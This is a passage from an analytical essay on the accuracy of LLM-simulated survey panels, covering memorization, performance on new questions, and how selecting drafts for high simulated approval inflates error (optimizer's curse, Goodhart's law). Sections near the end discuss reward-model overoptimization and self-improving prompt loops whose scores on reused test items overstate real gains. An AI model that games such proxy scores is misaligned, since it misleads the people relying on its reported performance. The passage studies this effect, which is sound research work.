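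Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had a language model predict the conclusions of experiments, and checked for memorization with experiments that appeared in 2024. The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on another 18%. This split doesn't prove memorization. It could arise if the model had memorized some results and not others, or if it consistently applied generalizations about how people behave, most of them correct.

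### Studies with no public results

The best evidence that simulations do more than reproduce memorized results comes from a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2026. They assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. Preregistration makes it less likely that the original researchers reported only the effects that worked.

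The procedure resembles a silicon sample with an extra step. GPT-4 received a study's design, its answer scales and a profile of a fictional participant. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, the profile gave the person's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology. GPT-4 then predicted how that person would respond after seeing a particular message or scenario. Ashokkumar and colleagues repeated this for each condition and took the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect. They then compared the predictions with the effects in real people.

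The predicted and actual effects were strongly correlated, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or publicly posted by the model's training cutoff. If the model had mainly been recalling results, its accuracy should have dropped sharply on those studies. The correlation also stayed high with prominent open-weight models.

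The 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, using a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The unpublished studies were different experiments, and if their effects varied more, that alone would raise the correlation. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 predicts better when it hasn't seen the answer.

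The model's errors also suggest that it was forecasting results rather than recalling them. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Memorizing the numbers wouldn't explain the doubling. Remembering only that a treatment had worked, and exaggerating by how much, could explain it for published studies but not for unpublished ones. taz adds that human forecasters overestimate effects in the same way.

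The correlations were lower in a second archive, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies (studies that each test many interventions at once), but they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with people's did better than using either alone, which suggests that the model's predictions contained information the forecasters didn't already have.

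A smaller study supports the same conclusion. TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* reports that GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of 600 people's answers to personality questions before any of them had answered, so no one could have published those answers beforehand.

Ashokkumar and colleagues' test rules out recall of the particular result, but not help from earlier studies of nearly the same message. Experiments on how to present climate policy or reduce hostility between parties belong to long lines of similar work, and GPT-4 was presumably trained on a good deal of it. Those earlier studies may not help it predict responses to the proposals found by a program that searches for unusual ones.

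The test is also about differences between conditions, and a panel can rank conditions well while getting their approval figures wrong. If two drafts have real approval of 57% and 61%, a panel that doubles effects would show them 8 points apart, but could put them at 65% and 73% or at 50% and 58%.

### How much of the premise survives

Ashokkumar and colleagues' results make it hard to maintain that simulated panels succeed mainly because they have memorized the answers. But memorization may still have improved any given panel's accuracy by an amount nobody has measured. Most studies don't include a test for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, in which only one tested the models on novel scenarios, and that one was the working-paper version of Ashokkumar and colleagues' project.

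Leaked poll results could make a panel look much more accurate than it is on new questions. If a panel has an average error of 3 points on known polls, but only 1 point on the questions whose results have leaked, then its average error on the rest is 5 points if half the questions have leaked and 11 points if 80% have. A company that hasn't checked for leakage has no good way to choose between these figures.

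I expect memorization to inflate accuracy more for approval levels than for comparisons between texts. A newspaper report of a poll normally leads with the percentage in favor, and other articles repeat it, while the effect of changing a sentence in an experiment may appear once in a journal. So past accuracy is most suspect for numbers like the 73% that the company wants to announce, and the best evidence against memorization is about comparisons between texts.

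## Accuracy on new questions that nobody optimized

Some researchers rule out memorization directly by having a simulated panel predict answers that people haven't given yet. Others hide part of an existing survey from a model and have it predict the missing answers. Both methods measure how much accuracy a panel loses when a question is new but wasn't picked by an optimizer for its high score.

### Degrees of novelty

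Suppose pollsters have already asked whether chatbots should share political opinions. A new question could depart from that one a little or a lot:

- It could reword the old question, for instance by replacing "chatbots" with "AI assistants".
- It could raise a new point on the same topic, such as whether an assistant may give its opinion once a user has asked twice.
- It could concern a topic that pollsters have never covered, such as a war that began last week.
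- It could be a new kind of proposal. Polls usually present one short statement, while a program might write a 300-word rule full of conditions and exceptions.

The company's shorter drafts raise new points on a fairly familiar topic. Its longer ones may also be a new kind of proposal.

Machine-learning researchers call an input "out of distribution" if it comes from a different population of inputs than the ones a model learned from. The term is just as useful for a draft that is unlike any of the questions on which someone has measured a panel's accuracy. Such a draft may still resemble a lot of what the underlying model read in training. The panel might do well on it, but its record on the measured questions is weak evidence that it will. An old question can also become out of distribution if opinion changes after the training data ends.

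Novelty is separate from selection, and the two can occur in any combination:

| | Nobody chose the question for its simulated approval | An optimizer chose the question for its simulated approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Old question** | A past poll used to validate a panel | The past poll question that the panel likes best |
| **New question** | A new survey question written by researchers | The company's winning draft |

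Comparing cells down the left-hand column isolates the accuracy lost because a question is new, and comparing cells across the bottom row isolates the accuracy lost through selection. Studies of new survey questions all belong in the bottom left cell, so they can show how far off the panel would be on a typical draft before the search begins, but not how far off it is on the winning draft.

### Predictions fixed before the survey

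In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of this kind. They examined whether simulated respondents could help designers choose among candidate questions for the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County.

Bafna and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 survey, containing that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered as each person the 22 questions due to be added to the survey in 2026. On 8 July 2026, before the new survey began, the researchers preregistered the predictions, the tests and the thresholds for success. A fresh sample of 1,161 residents then answered the real survey. GPT-4.1 can't have memorized their answers, because those answers didn't exist when it made its predictions.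 The researchers liken the design to prediction contests such as Pfänder's Silicon Sample Benchmark, in which entrants predict a megastudy's results before they come out.

The researchers put every question's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, ranked the questions by that average, and compared the predicted ranking with the real one. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.71. When they split the real respondents at random into two halves, the correlation between the halves' rankings was 0.98. Nearly all of the gap between 0.71 and 1 therefore comes from the model's errors rather than survey noise.

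The correlation of 0.71 is uncertain because it rests on only 22 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90. The code that produced the registered predictions also discarded valid simulated answers on four questions, and the predictions as registered give a correlation of 0.62. The researchers fixed the error using the stored responses and no 2026 data, so 0.71 is probably the fairer figure.

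They made the same kind of prediction about how much answers would vary and how groups would differ. They also repeated everything with two versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on earlier answers to the survey, using 85 people for each. The table gives the rank correlations with the real results.

| Ordering of the questions by | Prompted model | Fine-tuned on 2025 | Fine-tuned on 2024 | One half of the real sample against the other |
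|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

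The prompted model missed the registered threshold on variance and on ideology. The ideology result is weak evidence against the model, since conservatives and liberals in Baltimore hardly differ on windows and buses, and even the two halves of the real sample gave different results for where they differ most. The variance result is a more serious failure because simulated respondents agreed with one another too much. Fine-tuning only partly corrected the ordering, and it did not improve the average answers, which a company needs to estimate approval.

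### The size of the misses

The median error on the average answer was 0.06, or six points on a 100-point scale, and 14 of the 22 predictions fell within 0.10. The other eight missed by 0.23 on average, which raised the mean error to 0.11. Guessing the middle of the scale for every question would have been worse, with a mean error of 0.18.

The largest error was on walking, where the prediction was 0.30 and the real figure was 0.67. About 85% of simulated respondents said they walked somewhere a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. On where people would like to be living in three years, the prediction was 0.20 and the real figure was 0.51. Bafna and colleagues note that the largest errors were on questions that depend on a person's street, local housing market or plans to move.

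Novelty itself does not seem to have been the problem, because the model was more accurate on wholly new questions than on those repeated from 2024. Of the 22 questions, nine were wholly new, ten had appeared in the 2024 survey, and three had appeared before with a different answer scale. The 2025 answers that the model received covered only one of the ten questions from 2024. By the published figures, the mean error was 0.05 on the nine new questions and 0.17 on the ten from 2024. When the researchers left out those ten, the rank correlation rose to 0.80.

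This is encouraging for simulated panels, but there are only nine questions, and they cover about four subjects. Four are about neighborhood businesses and three are about how people opened their windows. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that the subject of a question can affect accuracy more than whether anyone has asked it before.

The same survey also shows how old questions can inflate a panel's measured accuracy. Six further questions repeated 2025 questions word for word, and every simulated respondent with a 2025 answer in its prompt gave that answer again. Real opinion on those six barely changed in a year, so the copied answers matched the new results almost perfectly. Adding them to the 22 raises the rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.86. One of the original 22, on whether people had opened a window in the past day, was also a repeat, but copying failed there. The panel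 predicted 64%, and the real figure was 37.5%.

The most relevant limitation for the company is that the 22 questions differed widely from one another. Their real averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.95, which makes them much easier to rank than drafts of a single rule. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that more similar candidates may be harder to rank.

### What one earlier reading is worth

The Baltimore study does not directly compare new questions with old ones of the same difficulty. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) makes that comparison on a much larger scale. It uses answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021, with each answer reduced to yes or no. The system represents the question, the person and the year as separate lists of numbers, called embeddings, and learns from the survey how to combine them to predict an answer. The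 question's embedding comes from a language model, Alpaca-7B, so the system can at least make a prediction for a question that has no survey answers.

They then hid different parts of the survey and had the system predict them. The AUC in the table is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen yes a higher score than a randomly chosen no. Guessing would achieve 0.5.

| What the researchers hid | AUC | Correlation with real population shares | Population shares predicted to within 5 points |
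|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers from individuals | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in a given year | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

Hiding a whole year of answers to a question reduces the system's accuracy only slightly if it has answers to the same question from another year. If it has no answers to the question from any year, it still predicts individuals' answers clearly better than chance, but about two thirds of its estimated population shares are off by more than 10 percentage points. Kim and Lee warn that a correlation of 0.68 can overstate how usable such predictions are.

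The system needs little earlier data on a question to predict its results. For questions that appeared in its training data in only one year, its average error in other years was 5.1 points. It also depended little on related questions. When the researchers removed entire blocks of questions on a topic for a year, the correlation with real shares was still 0.937. One real poll of a question therefore helped more than many polls of related questions, but the company's drafts have no earlier poll.

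Alpaca-7B is small and old, and a better model might lose less accuracy. Smaller and older language models did worse on the hidden questions, with AUCs of 0.573 and 0.661. But when Kim and Lee gave GPT-4o each person's answers to the ten most relevant questions, it was right about 70% of the time on hidden questions, compared with 67% for their own system, a small gain for a far larger model. Their test may also be too easy, because they hid questions at random. This usually leaves closely related questions in the training data, while a draft proposal with an unusual exception may have none there.

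*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study from Taiwan, gave three language models each person's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and had them predict the same person's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always guessing each question's most common answer and 58.3% for a random forest, a standard statistical model, trained on about 960 of the respondents.

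The three models averaged 67% accuracy on which party would best improve welfare but only 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The second question has an 11-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, yet the random forest still got 56%. Ku and colleagues think answers that follow from party loyalty are the easiest to predict, and that explanation fits most of their results. Their study is less relevant to approval totals, because the prompts already included the population's distribution of answers. The questions were new only in that the prompts withheld the person's answers to them, and the researchers did not test whether the models had seen the survey in training.

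### Current events

Pew Research Center tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on surveys from the first months of 2026. Its report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) gives an average error of 12 points across nearly 300 questions, with errors above 15 points on about 28% of them.

The new questions were not much harder than the old ones. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports an average error of 12 points on the 120 or more questions that Pew had asked before, whether or not opinion on them had changed much over the years. This equals the average for all the questions, so the new ones must also have averaged about 12 points.

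The panel was wrong about presidential approval, one of the most heavily polled questions. It put approval of Donald Trump at 46% in both January and April, when the real figures were 37% and 34%. Approval had last been that high in February 2025, so the model may have been reproducing an out-of-date figure. But most of the error came from overestimating approval among Republicans, which the panel put at 88% in April when it was 69%.

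The same exaggerated loyalty appeared on a subject that could not have been in the model's training data. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, after Anthropic had released the model. In the panel, 93% of Republicans approved of the US strikes, compared with 67% of real Republicans. The figure for Democrats, 9%, was exactly right. Total approval was 48% in the panel and 36% in reality. The model correctly predicted which party would support the strikes, a real success on a new topic, but overstated Republican support by 26 percentage points.

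Marking down Republican support for anything associated with Trump, as a company might do to correct for this, would have made the simulated answers to another new question less accurate. When asked whether immigration officers may cover their faces at work, 35% of simulated Republicans found it acceptable, compared with 67% of real ones. Claude missed by 21 points on this question, but GPT-5.1 must have done much better, because Pew Research Center includes it among those that at least one of the two models got within 5 points.

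Some of the largest errors had little to do with current events. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them. The synthetic panel predicted that 98% of Americans would answer China, but the real figure was 42%. Another 24% of real respondents thought both countries benefited equally, and 19% weren't sure.

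Verasight's results seem to differ, because its simulation did much better on heavily polled questions than on others. Morris and colleagues describe the error on newer or less prominent questions as roughly seven times worse, but they compare the two best-known questions with the worst of the others, so the typical difference must be smaller. The simulation also did well on Trump's approval, where Pew's panel missed by 12 points in April, so frequent polling evidently makes accuracy possible but doesn't guarantee it.

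Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* describes a broader test from December 2025, in which 2,000 US adults answered questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers. A language model predicted the same people's answers from their demographic traits and, by Verasight's account, failed on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and demographic prompts are among the weaker ways to build a panel. Pew's results, which came from a strong model with detailed profiles, are more persuasive evidence for the same conclusion.

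### People who have no opinion yet

Real people often know nothing about a new subject, but simulated respondents seldom say so, a problem that is partly hidden in old polls. In Baltimore, the simulated panel predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighborhood called Homeland, while 56% of real respondents said they did. When Pew Research Center asked how much people had heard about data centers, 26% of real respondents said they had heard nothing at all, compared with 3% of the simulated panel. Pew also reports that, across all the questions that offered a "not sure" option, real people were about four times as likely to choose it as simulated respondents.

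This can inflate approval even if the panel understands everyone's leanings perfectly. Suppose 17% of the public would say they are not sure about the company's rule, and the rest would split 73% to 27% in favor. Real approval is then

a(x) = (1 − 0.17) × 0.73 ≈ 0.61

If no simulated respondent is ever unsure, the panel reports 73%, an error of 12 points even before any optimization. The error would be similar for most drafts of the rule, so it wouldn't necessarily change their ranking, but it would badly mislead anyone who read the 73% as public support. A survey without a "not sure" option would hide the problem because undecided people would have to pick an answer, which could easily change once they heard more about the rule.

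### Interpolating between known questions

One explanation for such uneven results is that a simulated panel partly works by interpolation, which means estimating the answer to a new question from the answers to similar ones. In its simplest form, a predictor finds the known question q* that is closest in meaning to the new question q and reuses its result. If real approval never changes by more than L points for each unit of distance d between two questions, then

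|s(q) − a(q)| = |a(q*) − a(q)| ≤ L · d(q, q*)

The bound guarantees a small error only when the new question has a close neighbor and L is not too large. L is large when a small change in wording can have a large effect on opinion. For example, moving one "not" in a rule can reverse its meaning while leaving the text almost the same.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested whether language models do better than a simple baseline. The baseline turns each possible reply into a full sentence, such as one agreeing that automated cars would be fun, and picks the reply whose sentence is most similar to something the person has already said. It uses no knowledge about people or cars beyond what the similarity measure captures.

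They compared three recent language models with this sentence-matching baseline on two surveys, after revealing 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers. On the survey about automated cars, which has public data, all three models beat the baseline every time. On the other survey, which covers light electric vehicles and has never been online, their advantage was smaller, and with 20% of the answers revealed, none of them did significantly better than the baseline.

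Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may have trained on the public data or on the many similar studies of automated cars. Without such material, and with few answers to work from, the models may have relied on the similarity between sentences. The two surveys differ in topic as well as in whether their data were public, so the experiment can't separate the effect of memorized answers from that of broader familiarity with the subject. Either would help the panel less with an unusual rule than with a common poll question.

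The Baltimore results are evidence against the simplest version of this account. When Bafna and colleagues predicted the result of each new question from the 2025 question with the most similar text, the rank correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4.1. Their similarity measure was crude, since it compared words and matched questions about travel with one about attending religious services. Still, the model was clearly using more than the nearest question in its prompt. It may have interpolated from the many more surveys and commentary in its training data, or reasoned about how people in Baltimore live. Kim and Lee found that predictions were slightly better for questions that more closely resembled others, as interpolation would imply.

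### What this leaves of the third premise

The third premise of the argument against trusting the 73% figure is that an optimizer's proposals are new, so models have no results to memorize, and may be unlike anything in the surveys. The lack of memorized results matters less than the argument implies, because models predicted the Baltimore averages and the partisan divide over Iran without them, and GPT-4 did well on unpublished experiments. Novelty might reduce accuracy very little if an optimizer only rewords a rule on a well-polled topic.

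A more serious problem is that a proposal may be unlike anything in the surveys, especially if the optimizer can write freely. None of these studies tested long rules with conditions and exceptions. The closest evidence is the error on ordinary new questions, which ranged from a median of 6 points in Baltimore to an average of 12 in Pew's surveys, with some misses above 30. If a draft that nobody had selected had simulated approval of 73%, real approval in the low 60s or the mid 80s would be unsurprising.

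Those errors are also hard to anticipate, even between similar questions. Pew Research Center asked people how concerned they were about several costs of living. The panel somewhat overestimated concern about healthcare and consumer goods, and greatly underestimated concern about the price of electricity. Errors in opposite directions can change the order of the results, which an error shared by all three would not have done. The company's drafts may be no more alike than those questions, so their order could be wrong for the same reason.

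## How selecting for high simulated approval magnifies error

An optimizer picks the winning draft for its high simulated approval. Selecting this way inflates the winner's approval figure even if the panel's errors average zero.

A draft can score well because people would like it or because the panel overrates it. The top draft in a long list usually scores well for both reasons, so its real approval is usually lower than its score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is also why the students with the best marks on one exam tend to do slightly less well on the next.

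### The size of the shortfall

Suppose that real approval, a, follows a normal distribution across drafts with mean μ and standard deviation σ_a. The simulation error, e, is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_e, and is independent of real approval. Simulated approval is then s = a + e, and drafts with a given simulated approval have an average real approval of

E[a | s] = μ + h · (s − μ), where h = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_e²)

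With normal variables, the best prediction of a from s is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of s. The covariance is σ_a², because the error is unrelated to real approval, and the variance of s is σ_a² + σ_e². The slope h is therefore σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_e²), the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between drafts.

The winner's score also depends on how many drafts the optimizer compares. Let κ_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. On average, the winner then has

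simulated approval = μ + κ_n · √(σ_a² + σ_e²)

real approval = μ + h · κ_n · √(σ_a² + σ_e²)

and the selection gap is the difference between them, κ_n · σ_e² / √(σ_a² + σ_e²).

If the company's drafts have a mean approval of 50%, and real approval and error each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the panel's mean absolute error is 4.0 points. That is lower than the error of the panels in Baltimore and at Pew on new questions. Since h is 0.5, half of the winner's lead over the average draft is error.

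| Drafts compared | Winner's simulated approval | Winner's real approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 55% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 61% |

Real approval rises in every row, so the search is useful. A randomly chosen draft would have 50% approval and the best of the 1,000 would have about 66%. Choosing with the panel achieves about 70% of that possible gain. But the approval figure the panel reports for the winner is too high, with an average error of 11.5 points, compared with 4 points across all 1,000 drafts. If a draft scores 73%, the chance that its real approval is at least that high is below one in a thousand.

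The gap between simulated and real approval grows if the drafts are more alike. If their real approval varies by only 2 points, the best-scoring draft of 1,000 has simulated approval of 67% and real approval of 52%. Hardly any drafts are much more popular than the rest, so the top score is mostly due to simulation error. Real approval varies far more across past polls. If it varies by 20 points, picking the highest-scoring of ten polls produces a gap of under 2 points, compared with more than 5 for ten of the company's drafts. A panel could therefore do well at picking popular policies from old polls and still badly overstate support for a winning draft.

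### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. In their typical case, a decision maker pays analysts to estimate the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a version that takes one line. Let x̂ be the draft that the optimizer picks and x* the draft that people would like best. Then

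s(x̂) − a(x̂) ≥ s(x̂) − a(x*) ≥ s(x*) − a(x*)

The first step holds because no draft has higher real approval than x*, and the second because no draft has higher simulated approval than x̂. If the panel's error on each draft averages zero, the right-hand side also averages zero, so the average selection gap on the left can't be negative.

The proof would fail for a panel that systematically underrated the most popular draft. A panel that pulled every figure towards 50% might do this, and it could even understate support for the winner. However, GPT-4 erred in roughly the opposite direction in the survey experiments, predicting effects about twice as large as the real ones. A panel that doubled every difference between the company's drafts, and made no other mistake, would correctly pick the draft with 66% approval but report its approval as 82%.

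Smith and Winkler also calculated that if the options are equally good and the errors are independent, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when some options are truly better than others, but by less than they first calculated. Their correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54.

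Researchers who know statistics well still make this mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers from *Management Science* that used data to design decision policies. In 53 of them, the researchers estimated a model from data and used it to calculate how much their policy would help. To test this practice, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial refugee-matching problem in which no policy could beat random assignment, and the usual method still produced estimates of large gains. A company makes the same error if it uses a simulated panel to choose a draft and then uses that panel's approval figure as its evidence of public support.

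### Shrinkage in self-improvement loops

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, October 2026) measured h directly, though for AI systems that edit their own instructions rather than for simulated panels. In the experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote its instructions for a task, such as sorting bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted. In each round it wrote four new versions. A program scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions.

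In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 items not used for selection. To measure the shrinkage, they picked each round's best version using some of those items and scored it again on the rest. When they selected on 16 items, the winner kept only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage over the round's average, depending on the model and task. The normal model above predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and several test-set sizes. Using the actual distribution of improvements, which had some extreme values, reduced that error to 0.034. Animal breeders have long used the formula to predict how much of selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

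Over whole runs, the final score on 16 reused items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The program often found real improvements when it began with a poor one-sentence instruction, but there was much less to gain when it began with a good one. With a good starting instruction, the score on 16 reused items rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

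Hu and Tang found the same pattern in GEPA, a published program for optimizing prompts. With 16 validation items, the reported gain on a question-sorting task was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. When h is one half, the formula similarly predicts that the improvement in the company's drafts will be worthwhile but will look twice as large as it is.

These results are good evidence that selecting for high scores also selects for error, but the success with 256 items is less relevant to simulated panels. Much of the error in the loops came from scoring on so few items, and a larger test set reduces that kind of error. A simulated panel also has error from the model's inaccurate representation of the public, which would remain however many respondents were simulated.

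### A winner worse than a random draft

Real approval can also fall as the search gets larger, if the panel makes large errors on a few drafts. Suppose that simulated respondents approve of almost any rule that promises review by an independent ethics board, while real people see the promise as a way of dodging the question. One draft in a hundred contains the promise, and those drafts average 80% simulated approval and 40% real approval. Both real approval and error vary around their averages as much as before.

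The panel still looks accurate on randomly chosen drafts. Its average bias is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 points, and its mean absolute error rises only from 4.0 to 4.3 points. But about ten of the company's 1,000 drafts will contain the promise, and the company will almost certainly select the highest-scoring of those.

| Drafts compared | Winner's simulated approval | Winner's real approval |
|---|---|---|
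| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 54% |
| 100 | 77% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 45% |

The winner's real approval peaks at roughly ten drafts, and with 100 it is slightly below that of a random draft. The averages for 100 drafts combine two different outcomes. There is a 37% chance that no draft contains the promise, and the winner's real approval is then about 59%. Otherwise it is usually in the low 40s. Simulated approval keeps rising with more drafts, so the company would see no sign of a problem and might take the 91% as a reason to search harder next time.

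The company would not find the problem by using existing polls, however many it used. Pollsters ask whether people approve of the president or support a tax, and none of those questions contains a promise of review by an ethics board, so the panel's measured accuracy does not reflect its error on that promise. Testing the company's own drafts on people would be better, but a random sample of 30 drafts would still have a 74% chance of including none with that promise.

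The figure of one in a hundred drafts also assumes that the program writes each draft independently. Many optimizers instead edit the highest-scoring drafts so far, which would copy the promise into new ones. If a tenth of the drafts contained the promise, comparing 100 drafts would do about as much damage as comparing 1,000 does in the table.

### Goodhart's law and large errors

Economists and AI researchers discuss both outcomes as examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways this can happen into four types. Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the first table, where selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error. Manheim and Garrabrant say that only a perfect measure can avoid it. The ethics-board promise is an example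 of extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches cases so unlike the ordinary ones that the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks that relationship, as might happen if an optimizer inserted the promise into drafts to raise their scores. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party with different goals exploits the measure.

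*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. A company that knew μ and h could put its winning score of 73% into the formula and get the right answer, 61%. But for the ethics-board draft, the same formula would turn a score of 91% into an estimate of 70%, when real approval is 45%.

Whether real approval keeps rising depends partly on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. They keep only the options that score above some threshold and then raise the threshold without limit:

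- If the error has a light tail, so that P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) approaches zero as t grows, the average true value of the remaining options rises without limit, provided that true value itself has no upper limit. A normal distribution meets this condition.
- If the error has a heavy tail, roughly one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value falls back to that of a randomly chosen option. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

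Suppose a draft scores 80% when the average is 50%. The extra 30 points could be 15 points of real popularity and 15 of error, or they could all be error. If popularity and error are both normally distributed with standard deviations of 5 points, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely, because two moderate deviations are far more common than one enormous one. If the error has a heavy tail instead, one enormous error becomes the most likely explanation, and the score is then almost no evidence of whether people like the draft. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

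Approval can't exceed 100%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes selection when true value is bounded like this. As the number of drafts grows, the winner's true value approaches the top of its range if errors are normal, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. The Laplace distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially, is an intermediate case in which the winner's true value levels off. If the company's panel had Laplace errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's real approval would level off at about 57%, no matter how many drafts the program wrote.

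In all these cases the error is independent of real approval, and the winner is never worse than a random draft in the limit. The ethics-board draft does worse because the panel's largest errors fall on drafts that people dislike. Gui and colleagues prove that a milder dependence of error on approval can have the same result. Normally distributed errors that average zero are enough if they vary most among the worst options. In one of their simulations, the winner got worse as the search grew even though the score's rank accuracy was 0.83.

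Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which the error averages zero at every level of true value. In the same way, if a panel scored the most and least popular drafts exactly right but made unpredictable errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores would go to mediocre drafts.

### How large the errors of real panels get

The evidence on real scoring models is fairly reassuring. When Kwa and colleagues had a reward model score 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores were approximately normal. Gui and colleagues examined public data in which several reward models had scored answers to problems with known solutions. Selecting the highest-scoring answer rarely backfired, and only in code generation. But the data contained only 32 answers to each problem, too few to show what happens when selecting from 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model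 Overoptimization*, also saw quality fall as optimization continued. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depended on quality.

The Baltimore survey offers limited evidence about how often simulated respondents produce very large errors. If errors are normally distributed, their mean size is about 1.2 times their median size. On the 22 Baltimore questions, the mean error was 0.11, the median was 0.06, and the largest was about six times the median. This is consistent with a heavier tail than the normal distribution has, but 22 questions are too few to establish one. The questions also covered very different subjects, so errors on drafts of a single rule might be more uniform. Pew's panel had an average error of 12 points but missed by 56 points on which country benefits more from trade. Occasional very large errors are therefore realistic. The damage they would do depends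 on whether they fall mainly on unpopular drafts, which is harder to predict.

### Would a smaller search be safe?

Selection magnifies error even when a company compares only a few drafts. With the normally distributed errors in the first table, the average selection gap is 2 points for two drafts, 3 for three and more than 5 for ten, which is nearly half the gap for 1,000 drafts. When Hu and Tang's program used 16 test items, its winners lost at least 49% of their measured advantage, even though it compared only four versions in each round.

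A small search gives much better protection against rare features. A set of ten drafts has a 90% chance of not containing the ethics-board promise. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the search size approaches 1/δ, which is about 100 drafts for a fault in the top 1%. However, the search size has to include every draft the company discarded. If a program chose ten finalists from 1,000 drafts by simulated approval, the search size is still 1,000.

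Choosing the best of n is also relatively gentle optimization. With the normal errors above, going from a thousand drafts to a million would raise the average gap only from 11.5 points to about 17. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that for some heavy-tailed scores, too, the winner's expected score can grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of n, and concludes that best-of-n selection avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This is less comforting for approval figures, because they can't exceed 100% anyway and the ethics-board draft did its damage at 91%.

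### Would a larger panel help?

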